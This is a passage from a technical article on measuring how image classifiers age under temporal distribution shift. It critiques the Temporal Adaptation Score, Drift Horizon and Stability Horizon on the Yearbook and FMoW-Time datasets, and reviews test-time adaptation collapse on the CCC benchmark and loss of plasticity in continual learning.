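| 1 | 84% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 76% | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 77% | 13 | 11 | 27 |
| 4 | 68% | 22 | 20 | 47 |

The total passes 15 at the second step, so the Drift Horizon is 2.

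Accumulating the differences makes the measure sensitive to small changes that last. A model that stayed 5 points below its original accuracy would add 3 points to the total each period and pass the threshold in the sixth period. A sudden drop of 18 points would pass it immediately. If accuracy returned to within 2 points of its original value, the total would shrink.

The method resembles the cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories use to detect small, lasting shifts in a production process. That chart keeps separate totals for upward and downward shifts, whereas the Drift Horizon combines them by taking the absolute value. So a model whose accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and then 84% would also have a Drift Horizon of 2.

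Iovine and colleagues describe the crossing as the point where the drop in performance becomes statistically significant. But the formula doesn't include the number of test examples or an estimate of how much accuracy varies by chance, so whether a crossing is significant in the usual sense depends on how the developer chose ε and λ.

Unlike the other three measures, the Drift Horizon never uses the reference model's accuracy A(t + h, t + h). It compares A(t, t + h) with A(t, t), which is in the same row of the table. The period-3 model has the same accuracies as the period-1 model over its first two steps, so its Drift Horizon is also 2, even though their Temporal Adaptation Scores differ. The rotating and noisy streams in the circle example would also have identical Drift Horizons, since accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in both, but their TTRs would be 0.84 and 1, respectively.

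### Using the measures to decide when to retrain

The TTR gives the share of currently achievable accuracy that an old model still delivers. The Stability Horizon suggests how long a developer could wait between retrainings, and the TAS helps compare models that will stay in use for a known number of periods. The Drift Horizon estimates how soon someone who stopped updating a model would notice a change by watching its accuracy.

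A visible change does not always justify retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives an example in which the correct labels for each kind of input stay the same, but users' queries move towards the boundary between the classes, where the model makes more mistakes. The model's error rate rises, but retraining it on the unchanged data would produce the same model. If the rise is large enough, the Drift Horizon would register drift, while the TTR, measured on the queries, would stay at 1.

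Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tried to recognize such cases without training a second model. They estimate the old model's loss on current queries from its loss on similar labelled examples. They do this once with current examples and once with examples from the training period, then subtract:

relative staleness cost = (estimated loss using current examples) − (estimated loss using old examples)

Both estimates use the same queries, so their difference is zero if the queries are harder but the labelled data have not changed. Noisier labels can still change the difference. In both circle streams, the old line's error rate on labelled examples rises from 5% to 20%, so the staleness cost rises equally, although retraining helps only in the rotating stream. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) criticises this approach in general for assuming that the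 task's difficulty stays constant. Avoiding that assumption requires an estimate of how well a current model would do, such as the denominator of the TTR.

Even a real adaptation gap may cost less than retraining. Regol and colleagues add the cost of all prediction errors to the cost of every retraining and look for the schedule with the lowest total. They define

α = (cost of one retraining) / (cost of one error × number of predictions per period)

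If α is 0.1, one retraining counts the same as getting 10% of a period's predictions wrong. In the invented table, replacing the period-1 model in period 3 would cut the error rate from 24% to 10%. The saving of 0.14 is greater than α, so retraining would be worthwhile within that period. Replacing the period-3 model in period 5 would cut the error rate from 24% to 20%. That saving of 0.04 is less than α, so retraining would be worthwhile only if the new model kept its advantage for several more periods. The old model's raw decline is 14 points in both cases.

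This calculation uses the adaptation gap in points, which is A(τ, τ) × (1 − TTR). With a TTR of 0.95, retraining would gain 4 points if the reference model scores 80%, but 2 points if it scores 40%. A developer therefore needs both the ratio and the reference accuracy to estimate how many errors retraining would prevent.

### What the measures require

Iovine and colleagues state that their measures are retrospective and need labels throughout the sequence. Computing them for every training period also requires a model trained in each period, so T periods require T models and T(T + 1)/2 tests. The invented table requires 5 models and 15 tests. On Yearbook, with yearly periods from 1930 to 2013, a complete table would take 84 models and 3,570 tests for each training method.

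A single score takes less work. One TTR needs two models, and one TAS needs the old model and n reference models. The Drift Horizon needs only the old model and fresh labels, so a developer could update the running total as each period's labels arrive.

Developers must retrain a model before they can calculate the measures that use a reference model, so the scores can guide only later decisions, and only if the future resembles the past. For example, a developer might calculate the Stability Horizon on ten years of old data and use it to set a retraining schedule. Iovine and colleagues propose that future research look for approximations that work while a model is in use.

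Regol and colleagues' method fits a simple regression to the known scores in a train-by-test table and uses it to forecast the missing ones, including those of models not yet trained. The regression uses the training period, the test period, the time between them and a measure of how far the inputs have recently shifted. The forecasts and their uncertainty then determine whether to retrain.

In a preliminary test on Yearbook, Regol and colleagues' method had seven past periods to learn from and eight retraining decisions to make. They added up the combined cost of errors and retraining over a range of values of α. Their method scored 0.0120 (lower is better), compared with 0.0195 for the best version of Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's method and 0.0105 for a schedule chosen with full hindsight. The method forecasts future scores from past ones, so a sudden change unlike anything in the earlier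 periods could make its forecasts wrong.

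## What the 2026 metrics found, and where they can mislead

Iovine and colleagues tested their measures on Yearbook and FMoW-Time, rerunning every experiment from scratch with Wild-Time's official code. They wanted to know whether the measures add information beyond in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and whether they work on datasets that change in different ways.

### Methods and settings

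The team compared seven ways of training a model on data that arrive year by year:

- Ordinary training fits a separate model to each year's data.
- CORAL adds a penalty when the features that the network computes have different averages or correlations in different periods.
- Fine-tuning keeps training the same model on each new year.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) is fine-tuning with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered in earlier years.
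- Synaptic Intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but estimates each parameter's importance during training.
- A-GEM stores examples from earlier years and adjusts each update to avoid doing worse on them.
- MoCo+SML learns image features without labels, then passes them to classifiers designed for continuous streams of data.

The last method is the team's own. *Towards Streaming Land Use Classification of Images with Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Iovine, Ziffer and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with preliminary results on FMoW-Time.

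Iovine and colleagues trained models on ten different years of FMoW-Time and tested each on the six years after its training year. They set the Stability Horizon's tolerance δ to 0.6, so a model still counted as stable after losing 40% of its reference accuracy. They set the Drift Horizon's threshold λ to 0.15, or 15 percentage points. They chose these values to ignore small yearly fluctuations while still detecting substantial drift. They do not give the value of ε, the tolerance for random variation. On Yearbook, where Wild-Time's standard window is ten years, they calculated only the Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS).

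### Results on the two datasets

The FMoW-Time results cover six of the methods:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | TAS | Stability Horizon | Drift Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo+SML | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
| SI | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
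| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |

Iovine and colleagues report that their own method had the highest in-distribution accuracy but lost more of it than any method except A-GEM. They contrast this with SI and fine-tuning, which kept more of their accuracy for longer.

On Yearbook, MoCo+SML did best:

| Method | TAS | Lowest TAS | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Lowest out-of-distribution |
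|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo+SML | 97.8% | 89.3% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary training | 96.8% | 73.1% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 70.3% |
| EWC | 96.4% | 72.9% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 96.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% | 87.5% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% | 92.4% | 70.3% |
| SI | 96.2% | 75.8% | 93.8% | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| A-GEM | 96.2% | 61.0% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 56.5% |

These out-of-distribution scores are well above the 79.50% that ordinary training reached in Wild-Time's main results. That figure comes from a single model trained on portraits up to 1970 and tested on all the later ones, some more than 40 years newer, a split Yao and colleagues picked because it had the largest gap. The scores here are averaged over many training years and cover only portraits from shortly after each one.

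Dividing a method's out-of-distribution accuracy by its TAS gives a rough estimate of how accurate its reference models were. The estimate is rough because an average of yearly ratios is not quite the ratio of the averages. On Yearbook, each estimate is within one point of the method's in-distribution average. So difficulty hardly changed when averaged over the whole period, and the adaptation gap accounts for nearly all of the average decline of 2 to 4 points. This is partly a result of the averaging, because most years serve as both a training year and a later test year, so a hard decade lowers both averages.

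On FMoW-Time, the reference models for five of the six methods appear slightly more accurate than the in-distribution average, which would mean the later images were a little easier. Fine-tuning's average decline is 5.4 points, but its estimated adaptation gap is 8.6 points. If these estimates are right, the usual comparison understated how outdated the satellite models were, whereas Iovine and colleagues mainly warn that it can overstate this.

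### The fall in accuracy around 1970

Iovine and colleagues' main example of harder data is MoCo+SML on Yearbook. Around 1970, its accuracy was about 99% on the training year and 77% on later years, but its TAS was close to 90%. They conclude that the drop was largely due to harder data, and note that in-distribution accuracy also declined in the following years.

A later accuracy of 77% and a TAS of 90% imply that the reference models averaged 77 / 0.90, or about 86%. The decline then splits into

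99 − 77 = (99 − 86) + (86 − 77)

22 points = 13 points of difficulty change + 9 points of adaptation gap

So harder data account for about 60% of the fall. This could not be seen from the TAS alone, because an old model with 89% accuracy would also have a TAS of 90% if the reference models averaged 99%, and its whole decline would then be adaptation gap. The evidence that the data became harder is the drop in accuracy from 99% to 86% between models tested on data from their own years.

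That drop partly reflects an unusually good starting year. The years after 1970 were about 9 points harder, instead of 13, when measured from MoCo+SML's in-distribution average of 95.0%. The test sets are also small. Yao and colleagues held back a tenth of each year's portraits for in-distribution tests, or about 52 a year in the early 1970s, so one portrait changes a year's score by about 2 points. But a ten-year average uses roughly 520 portraits, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

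A TAS of 90% also makes the old model look better adapted than it was. On a two-way choice, guessing already gives about 50%, so the chance-corrected ratio is

(77 − 50) / (85.6 − 50) = 0.76

The old model had kept about three quarters of the reference models' advantage over guessing, so it had lost about a quarter of what training could provide, not a tenth. The correction matters much less on FMoW-Time, which has 62 categories, where it lowers fine-tuning's score only from 76% to 75%.

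Other evidence supports the claim that some portraits from this period were hard. Holzinger and Colletti's largest convolutional network, trained on portraits up to 1978, scored only 85.9% on 1978 itself. Yao and colleagues provide a broader comparison in their appendix, where they tested a model trained on portraits from all years on those taken after 1970:

| Yearbook model | Average after 1970 | Worst year after 1970 |
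|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, portraits up to 1970 | 79.50% | 63.09% |
| Ordinary training, portraits from all years | 94.57% | 78.57% |

(The appendix gives 81.98% and 69.62% for the older model, but those are the main text's scores for fine-tuning.)

Yao and colleagues concluded from the higher scores of the model trained on all years that difficulty did not cause the decline. That is mostly right for the average. The in-distribution score was 97.99%, so the decline of 18.5 points consists of 3.4 points of difficulty change and 15.1 points of adaptation gap. But the model trained on all years scored only 78.57% in its worst year, almost 20 points below the in-distribution score. Both teams can be right, because Yao and colleagues' conclusion covers the four decades after 1970 as a whole, while the other team's covers a difficult stretch within them.

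The comparison may understate how difficult the data is. The test set contains every portrait taken after 1970, and from Yao and colleagues' description, the model trained on all years seems to have learned from nine tenths of them. That overlap could raise the model's scores, so its low score in the worst year is harder to explain unless that year's portraits are difficult.

Iovine and colleagues plot yearly results only for MoCo+SML, so it is unclear whether the 1970s were equally hard for the other methods they tested. Fine-tuning had at least one bad result that harder data cannot explain. Its lowest TAS was 72.9%, and its out-of-distribution accuracy never fell below 70.3%. In the training year with the lowest TAS, its reference models must therefore have averaged at least 96.4% (70.3 / 0.729), so the adaptation gap was at least 26 points.

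That year may have been 1930, the first in the dataset. Ordinary training, fine-tuning and EWC all have the same lowest accuracy, 70.3%. Such a match would be unlikely in most years, but in the first year the three methods are effectively the same because there is no earlier model to build on. Wild-Time has only about 210 training portraits per year for the early 1930s. A model trained on so few might have classified later portraits poorly because it had never learned the task well, even if portraits had hardly changed. A low TAS can therefore result from an old model that was poor to begin with, as well as from one that has become outdated.

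### Dividing by each method's own accuracy

The TAS compares each method with a retrained version of itself, so a method can score well by learning little. A classifier that labels every portrait "female" is right about half the time no matter when it was trained, so its TAS is 100%. The published results include a milder case on Yearbook, where A-GEM and fine-tuning both have a TAS of 96.2%, although fine-tuning was 5.2 points more accurate on later portraits.

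On FMoW-Time, dividing by the estimated reference accuracy changes the ranking of the methods. SI has a higher TAS than fine-tuning (80.1% against 75.9%), even though fine-tuning was more accurate both in distribution and out of distribution. SI scores higher because its estimated reference accuracy is lower (33.5% against 35.7%).

Iovine and colleagues present the TAS as a relative measure that complements accuracy, and their tables include both. For a developer who has already chosen a method, that method's own retrained accuracy is the right comparison, because it shows what retraining would gain. Comparing different methods requires the same denominator for every method. In 2022, Yao and colleagues similarly plotted the best in-distribution accuracy of any method as an upper limit for all. The last column of the next table divides each method's out-of-distribution accuracy by the highest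 estimated reference accuracy, which is fine-tuning's 35.7%.

| Method | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Estimated own reference | TAS | Score with shared reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 27.1% | 35.7% | 75.9% | 76% |
| SI | 26.8% | 33.5% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 25.7% | 34.5% | 74.6% | 72% |
| CORAL | 24.8% | 33.4% | 74.2% | 69% |
| MoCo+SML | 21.3% | 33.6% | 63.4% | 60% |
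| A-GEM | 6.9% | 16.1% | 42.9% | 19% |

A-GEM's score drops by more than half because its own reference models were so poor. The conclusion that MoCo+SML aged badly on satellite images holds with either denominator. The order of SI and fine-tuning reverses, but neither order means much because their accuracies differ by 0.3 points and the published tables do not show how much scores varied between training runs.

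With a shared reference, the repaired score ranks methods in the same order as their out-of-distribution accuracy, because it divides every accuracy by the same number. It is therefore useful for comparing years or datasets of different difficulty, but it adds nothing to plain accuracy when choosing between methods on the same test data.

A shared reference can still be a poor one. In Wild-Time's streaming setup, each model trains for only 500 steps per year. Yao and colleagues trained their main FMoW-Time model for 3,000 steps on 76,863 images from the earlier years, and it scored 54.07% on the later ones. The comparison is loose because the test years differ, but this outdated model scored far above the 35.7% used here as a stand-in for ideal adaptation.

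### What clipping removes

An old model as good as that one would have a Temporal Transfer Ratio (TTR) well above 1. Iovine and colleagues would clip the ratio to 1 to keep the score between 0 and 1 and easy to interpret. After clipping, a model that beats a poor reference gets the same score as one that matches a good reference.

On Wild-Time's hospital-readmission task, the model trained on earlier years scored 61.33% on later patients, while a model trained on all years scored only 57.18%, a ratio of 1.07. Clipping the ratio to 1 would suggest that the old model was fully up to date, and would hide a sign that the model trained on all years was not a reliable guide to what accuracy was achievable.

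FMoW-Time is prone to the same problem because the amount of data varies so much by year. With ordinary training, the 2011 model would train on 19,237 images but the reference model for 2013 on only 3,465. The older model could easily do better, even on images from 2013.

Clipping can also make a model that has not aged look slightly outdated. Suppose the old model and the reference are equally good, but random variation gives ratios of 1.05 in one year and 0.95 in the next. The average is 1, but if the developer first clips each ratio at 1, the average falls to 0.975 because clipping removes the upward error and keeps the downward one. Publishing the unclipped ratios would avoid both problems. A developer could still cap the final score for readability, as long as readers can see how often the old model did better than the reference.

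### A six-year limit set by the test window

The Drift Horizons on FMoW-Time all lie between 6.0 and 6.7 years. Iovine and colleagues see in this "a common temporal limit beyond which adaptation becomes ineffective". The yearly values for fine-tuning suggest another explanation:

2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7

The tests covered only six years, so the horizons of 7 are placeholders for models whose running total never crossed the threshold. Eight of the ten fine-tuning models never crossed it, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the test. If the tests had covered ten years, with 11 as the placeholder and no more crossings, the average would have been 9.6.

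Iovine and colleagues explain the placeholder and caution that it is not an actual duration, but they still average it with the measured values and interpret the result. It would be more accurate to report that two of ten models crossed the threshold within six years. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, would work here too.

The Stability Horizon has the same limit. Fine-tuning's yearly values are 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the four 6s mean only that the model was still acceptable in the last test year. The average of 5.1 years would probably be higher with a longer test.

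### Repairing the Drift Horizon

A-GEM's results give another reason to doubt the Drift Horizon. Its accuracy fell by more than half, from 16.2% to 6.9%, yet its Drift Horizon of 6.3 years is close to fine-tuning's. One reason is that the threshold is in percentage points. A model that starts at 16% has few points to lose, so even a severe relative loss moves it toward the threshold slowly.

The missing value of ε matters here too. If ε were 1 point, a model that stayed 9.3 points below its starting accuracy would add 8.3 points a year and cross the 15-point threshold in the second year. To avoid crossing it for six years, ε would have to be at least 6.8 points, which is not a small tolerance for a model with 16% accuracy. The averages may hide large differences between training years, but anyone trying to reproduce the horizons would still need to know ε.

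The Drift Horizon also leaves out the reference model, so it changes when data become harder for every model. That may suit someone who wants to know when users will notice more errors, but it means the Drift Horizon cannot help separate adaptation from difficulty. Iovine and colleagues present all three summary measures as doing so together.

It also makes no sense to count improvements as degradation. Holzinger and Colletti's network did 5.5 points better on portraits from after 1978 than on those from 1978. With ε at 1 point and λ at 15, a steady improvement of that size would cross the threshold in the fourth year.

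Both problems disappear if the running total uses the adaptation gap instead of the change in accuracy:

Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + [A(t + h, t + h) − A(t, t + h)] − ε)

In the invented five-period table from the previous section, the period-1 and period-3 models both had a Drift Horizon of 2, with ε at 2 points and λ at 15. The period-1 model's adaptation gaps are 6 and 14 points in its first two later periods, so the new total reaches 4 and then 16, which crosses the threshold and keeps the horizon at 2. The period-3 model's gaps are 1 and 4 points, so its total goes from 0 to 2 and does not cross the threshold. That is the right result for a model that stayed close to its references on harder data. This fix requires a reference model for every period.

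### Repairing the Stability Horizon

The formula for the Stability Horizon can skip over an early failure, although the team's own description of its FMoW-Time results treats the first drop below the tolerance as the end of the horizon. The formula would match that description if it required every year up to the horizon to pass:

SH(t) = the largest h for which TTR(t, t + k) ≥ δ for every k from 0 to h

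A developer who wants to know how long a model is safe to use would need this version. Its horizon is never longer than the published one, so the published values are upper limits on the time to the first failure within the six-year window. Readers can't tell from the values alone how many of them a temporary dip affects.

When the test sets are small, the stricter version could end the horizon of an otherwise fine model because of one unlucky year. A reasonable compromise would be to require two failures in a row and end the horizon just before the first.

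### Transfer and adaptation

All of these repairs keep the old model as it was at the end of its training, so it has had no chance to adapt to later data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026), which Ziffer and Della Valle co-wrote, uses "adaptation" for what a learner does after a change, when it receives new examples and updates itself. According to the guide, research on data streams tries to make this as fast as possible, because the model's predictions are unreliable in the meantime. The TAS instead measures how well what a model learns in one period carries over to later ones, which is usually called transfer.

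Iovine and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the basic ratio a "transfer" ratio and describing the TAS as a measure of how well a model generalizes to future periods. The distinction would be only terminological if they had tested only separately trained models. But fine-tuning, EWC, SI and A-GEM keep learning, and the TAS can reward them for failing to adapt.

A learner that stops learning after its first year has a perfect TAS from then on, however bad its predictions become. It is still given each year's data, but its 1950 and 1960 versions are the same model, so they are equally accurate on portraits from 1960. The TTR is the 1950 version's accuracy divided by the 1960 version's, which is 1. A learner that makes good use of the 1960 data will be more accurate on 1960 portraits, which increases the denominator and lowers the score of its 1950 version.

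SI's high score on FMoW-Time may be a mild form of this. SI limits how far the model's parameters move, and its in-distribution accuracy was 1.7 points below fine-tuning's. Learning less from each new year would lower that accuracy and raise the TAS. The tables do not show whether this happened, because other differences between the methods could have the same effect.

For an updating learner, a better test would compare its accuracy after each update with the accuracy of a separate model trained for the same period. On this test, the stalled learner would fall further and further behind. The TAS would still be useful under another name, as a measure of how long a snapshot of the learner would stay accurate if updates stopped.

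### Which conclusions hold up

The paper starts from the point that you can't tell the cause of a fall in accuracy from the fall alone, which needs no experiment to support it. The 1970 example is a real case in which harder data account for more than half of a large decline, though it covers only one method and one stretch of years.

Iovine and colleagues go further and suggest that, in many cases, what looked like a failure to generalize may reflect "a slower but still effective adaptation process". Their experiments do not support this, because they did not track whether learners regained accuracy as data from the later years arrived. The average results also do not suggest that harder data was the main cause of most declines, since the reference models were about as accurate in later years as in the training years.

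No other team appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. One would not be especially difficult, because Iovine and colleagues released code for computing the measures, and Wild-Time's data and training code are public. The most informative addition would be the yearly reference accuracies of all seven methods on Yearbook, each averaged over several training runs. If every method's reference accuracy dropped in the 1970s, the portraits would be the likely cause, whereas a drop only in MoCo+SML's would have more to do with the features it learned.

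## Experiments in which the difficulty of the data is held constant

The comparisons so far use a second model to estimate how hard the later data were. Researchers can instead build a stream of data that never gets harder, so that a lasting fall in accuracy must come from the learner. To do this, they have to use artificial changes in the data, and the strength of the evidence depends on which models the difficulty stays constant for.

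### Image corruptions calibrated to one model

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a stream of images with constant difficulty to examine test-time adaptation, in which a classifier keeps adjusting to the images it receives without access to their labels. The dominant method, Tent, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident.

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, snow and noise. Some studies joined the corruptions at their highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues found that this stream was too short to reveal slow failures. The corruptions also differed so much in difficulty that accuracy rose or fell sharply whenever the corruption changed.

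Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), keeps difficulty steady in five steps:

1. Apply two corruptions to each image, each with a severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. For every pair of corruptions and every combination of severities, corrupt the same 5,000 photographs and record the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without any adaptation. With 210 ordered pairs and 441 combinations of severities, this took about 463 million corrupted images.
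3. Choose a target accuracy: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium or 2% for CCC-Hard.
4. Move from the first corruption to the second by lowering the severity of one or raising that of the other, one small step at a time, along a path that keeps ResNet-50 near the target. Show 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step.
5. Continue to another corruption in the same way until the stream contains 7.5 million images.

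### Adaptation that ends below its starting point

Press and colleagues say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-50 with some of the methods they tested.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch normalization only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
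| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA, a version of Tent that skips images with uncertain or repetitive predictions, looked stable on the joined ImageNet-C stream, where it more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy. Its failure appeared only on the longer stream, CCC-Medium, where its accuracy averaged 1.1%. Harder images cannot explain this, because the unadapted model still classified 17.3% of the same images correctly.

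For each batch of images, the "batch normalization only" method recalculates the averages that the network uses to scale its internal signals. It carries nothing over to the next batch, so its errors cannot build up. The other methods, including Tent, carry changes forward. In a two-dimensional example by Press and colleagues, Tent first moved the model towards high accuracy, but when the data contained a lot of noise in an unhelpful direction, it continued past that point to a model that was confident and often wrong.

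RDumb, the method the paper is named after, runs ETA and restores the original model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. This works because ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 200 batches, and its accuracy then falls more slowly than it rose. Press and colleagues chose the interval using four other corruptions, on which any interval from 500 to 2,000 batches gave an accuracy between 46.0% and 46.7%.

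RDumb did better than every earlier method on all the streams in the table. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, came closest. But when Press and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the unadapted transformer's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%. RDumb can also do worse than no adaptation. With a Swin transformer on CCC-Hard, it averaged 8.0%, compared with 9.3% without adaptation.

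Later work has kept the benchmark and tried to improve the resets. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) object that resets at fixed intervals happen whether or not the model is close to collapse, and that a full reset discards useful learning and causes a sharp drop in accuracy. Their method resets the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and it restores only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. They report a 44.12% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard, which is presumably a relative gain, since accuracy there is so low.

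*RDumb++* (2026) also resets when it detects signs of drift, but tests this on CCC-Medium streams of one million images. That is not much longer than the 750,000 images on which ETA had looked stable, so a slow collapse could go unnoticed.

### What the calibration holds constant

CCC holds an old model's accuracy, A(t, τ), constant, but not a reference model's accuracy, A(τ, τ). Suppose that heavy noise and low contrast both reduce ResNet-50's accuracy to 17%. A model trained on noisy photographs might reach 40%, and one trained on low-contrast photographs 70%, because low contrast destroys less information. A learner that adapted perfectly would lose 30 percentage points when the stream moved from low contrast to noise, even though the calibrated difficulty had not changed.

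A short dip in accuracy on CCC could therefore reflect either harder data or a failure to adapt, but a collapse that lasts for millions of images indicates a failure to adapt, because the method for choosing corruptions stays the same throughout the stream. On CCC-Medium, moving from one corruption to the next takes 34 steps on average, so a stream of 7.5 million images contains roughly 44 transitions at the slowest speed and 220 at the fastest. Over that many transitions, the later part of the stream should be about as hard as the earlier part for any model.

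Even for ResNet-50, the difficulty is only approximately constant. The algorithm in the paper's appendix chooses the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target, so individual steps can be easier or harder.

Other networks have quite different accuracy on the same data. Without adaptation, the nine networks that Press and colleagues tried scored between 12.2% and 47.8% on CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard, ResNet-50 scored only 1.5%, but the vision transformer scored 22.0%. Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers was also stable over the stream, so the calibration seems to carry over in that respect.

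*SloMo-Fast* (2025) deliberately varies difficulty. Alongside CCC, it uses one stream that orders corruptions from easiest to hardest, as measured by the original model's errors, and another that reverses the order. A fixed model has the same average accuracy on both because they contain the same corruptions. If an adapting model has lower average accuracy on one, the cause must be how the order affected its learning.

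The changes in CCC are pure covariate shift, because the photographs and their labels stay the same and only the artificial corruption changes. Real cameras do encounter fog and gather dust, but real drift also brings new objects and changes in what labels mean. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes *RDumb* for testing only corruptions. It also reports long-run failures on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, which include drawings and paintings of objects, so collapse is not confined to artificial corruptions. But collapse is not inevitable, since Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, even after 100 million images.

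### Long sequences of equally hard tasks

A model can get worse at learning new tasks even when it is given the correct labels for each one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call this loss of plasticity (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). It differs from forgetting, which is poor performance on old tasks. They measured it by testing each network on the task it had just been trained on.

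Their main experiment, Continual ImageNet, uses 1,000 classes of photographs. Each task is to tell two of the classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network trains on 600 images of each class, going through them 250 times, and then classifies 100 new images of each. Before each new pair, the researchers reset the network's final layer and keep the rest of what it has learned. There are about half a million possible pairs, so the sequence can continue for thousands of tasks.

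Some pairs are harder to tell apart than others, but the researchers chose them at random, so the 2,000th task is no harder on average than the first. This holds for every model, unlike the calibration of CCC. To even out differences between tasks, they repeated the experiment 30 times with different sequences and averaged the results over groups of 50 tasks, so each point on the long-run curve is an average over 1,500 tasks.

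An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would score 50%, so the network kept (77 − 50) / (89 − 50) = 0.69 of its accuracy above chance. By the 2,000th task, it had lost nearly all its advantage over a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The linear network cannot lose plasticity, because resetting its final layer for each new task resets the whole network.

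The network's accuracy on its latest task falls by 12 points although the tasks are no harder. If the network were used as its own reference model, this fall would look like a change in difficulty. An updating learner is therefore a poor reference model for itself here, as it is in the scores of Iovine and colleagues.

In a second experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the difficulty did rise. The network first had to distinguish five classes from CIFAR-100, another collection of small pictures. The researchers then added five more at a time until there were 100, and the network kept training on the old ones. Accuracy would fall even for a perfect learner, because there are more classes to confuse, so at each stage the researchers compared the continuing network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes,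 and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower, which is an adaptation gap for an updating learner.

In a third experiment, the tasks are equally hard in a stricter sense. Each task is to recognize handwritten digits after the researchers have scrambled the pixels, using the same rearrangement for every image in the task. The networks connect every pixel to every unit in the first layer and have no information about which pixels are neighbours, so every rearrangement should be equally hard for a newly initialized network. For a convolutional network, which uses patterns among neighbouring pixels, the original images would be easier than the scrambled ones. Over 800 tasks, accuracy first rose and then fell steadily.

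### Restoring the ability to learn

As the networks lost plasticity on the scrambled digits, more of their units stopped responding to any input, their weights grew, and their remaining units became more redundant. Dohare and colleagues designed a remedy, continual backpropagation, that occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a new one:

1. Keep a running score of each unit's usefulness, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
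2. At intervals, pick the least useful unit among those that have existed for a minimum number of updates.
3. Give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this method replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. It eliminated the gap to the network trained from scratch, and it outperformed existing methods on Continual ImageNet. A simpler method, penalizing large weights, also let the network keep improving on Continual ImageNet over at least 5,000 tasks. These changes to the learner prevented the decline on the same kind of tasks, which is further evidence that the tasks did not cause it.

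### Abrupt and gradual change

Most of these tasks change suddenly and completely, while natural drift usually leaves much of the old task intact. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested whether the suddenness causes the loss of plasticity. They added intermediate stages to benchmarks with abrupt changes, for example by mixing data from the old and new tasks in gradually changing proportions. The networks kept their ability to learn much longer. Liu and Mou conclude that existing benchmarks may exaggerate the problem, and ask that future ones control how abrupt the changes are.

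The intermediate stages are sometimes easier than the original tasks. For tasks with random labels, Liu and Mou fade the old labels into an equal probability for every class before fading in the new ones. At the halfway point, all images have the same target, which is trivial to learn. Scores from these stages are therefore not comparable with scores on the original tasks.

Slower change does not always prevent the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also tested networks on a small regression problem in which one of several slowly changing input bits flips at regular intervals, while the rule that produces the answers stays fixed. Networks with two common types of unit still deteriorated to the level of a linear model. However, these networks had only five hidden units and were too small to represent the rule exactly. None of these experiments used naturally drifting data, so it remains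 unknown how much plasticity a large network would lose on something like 80 years of yearbook portraits.

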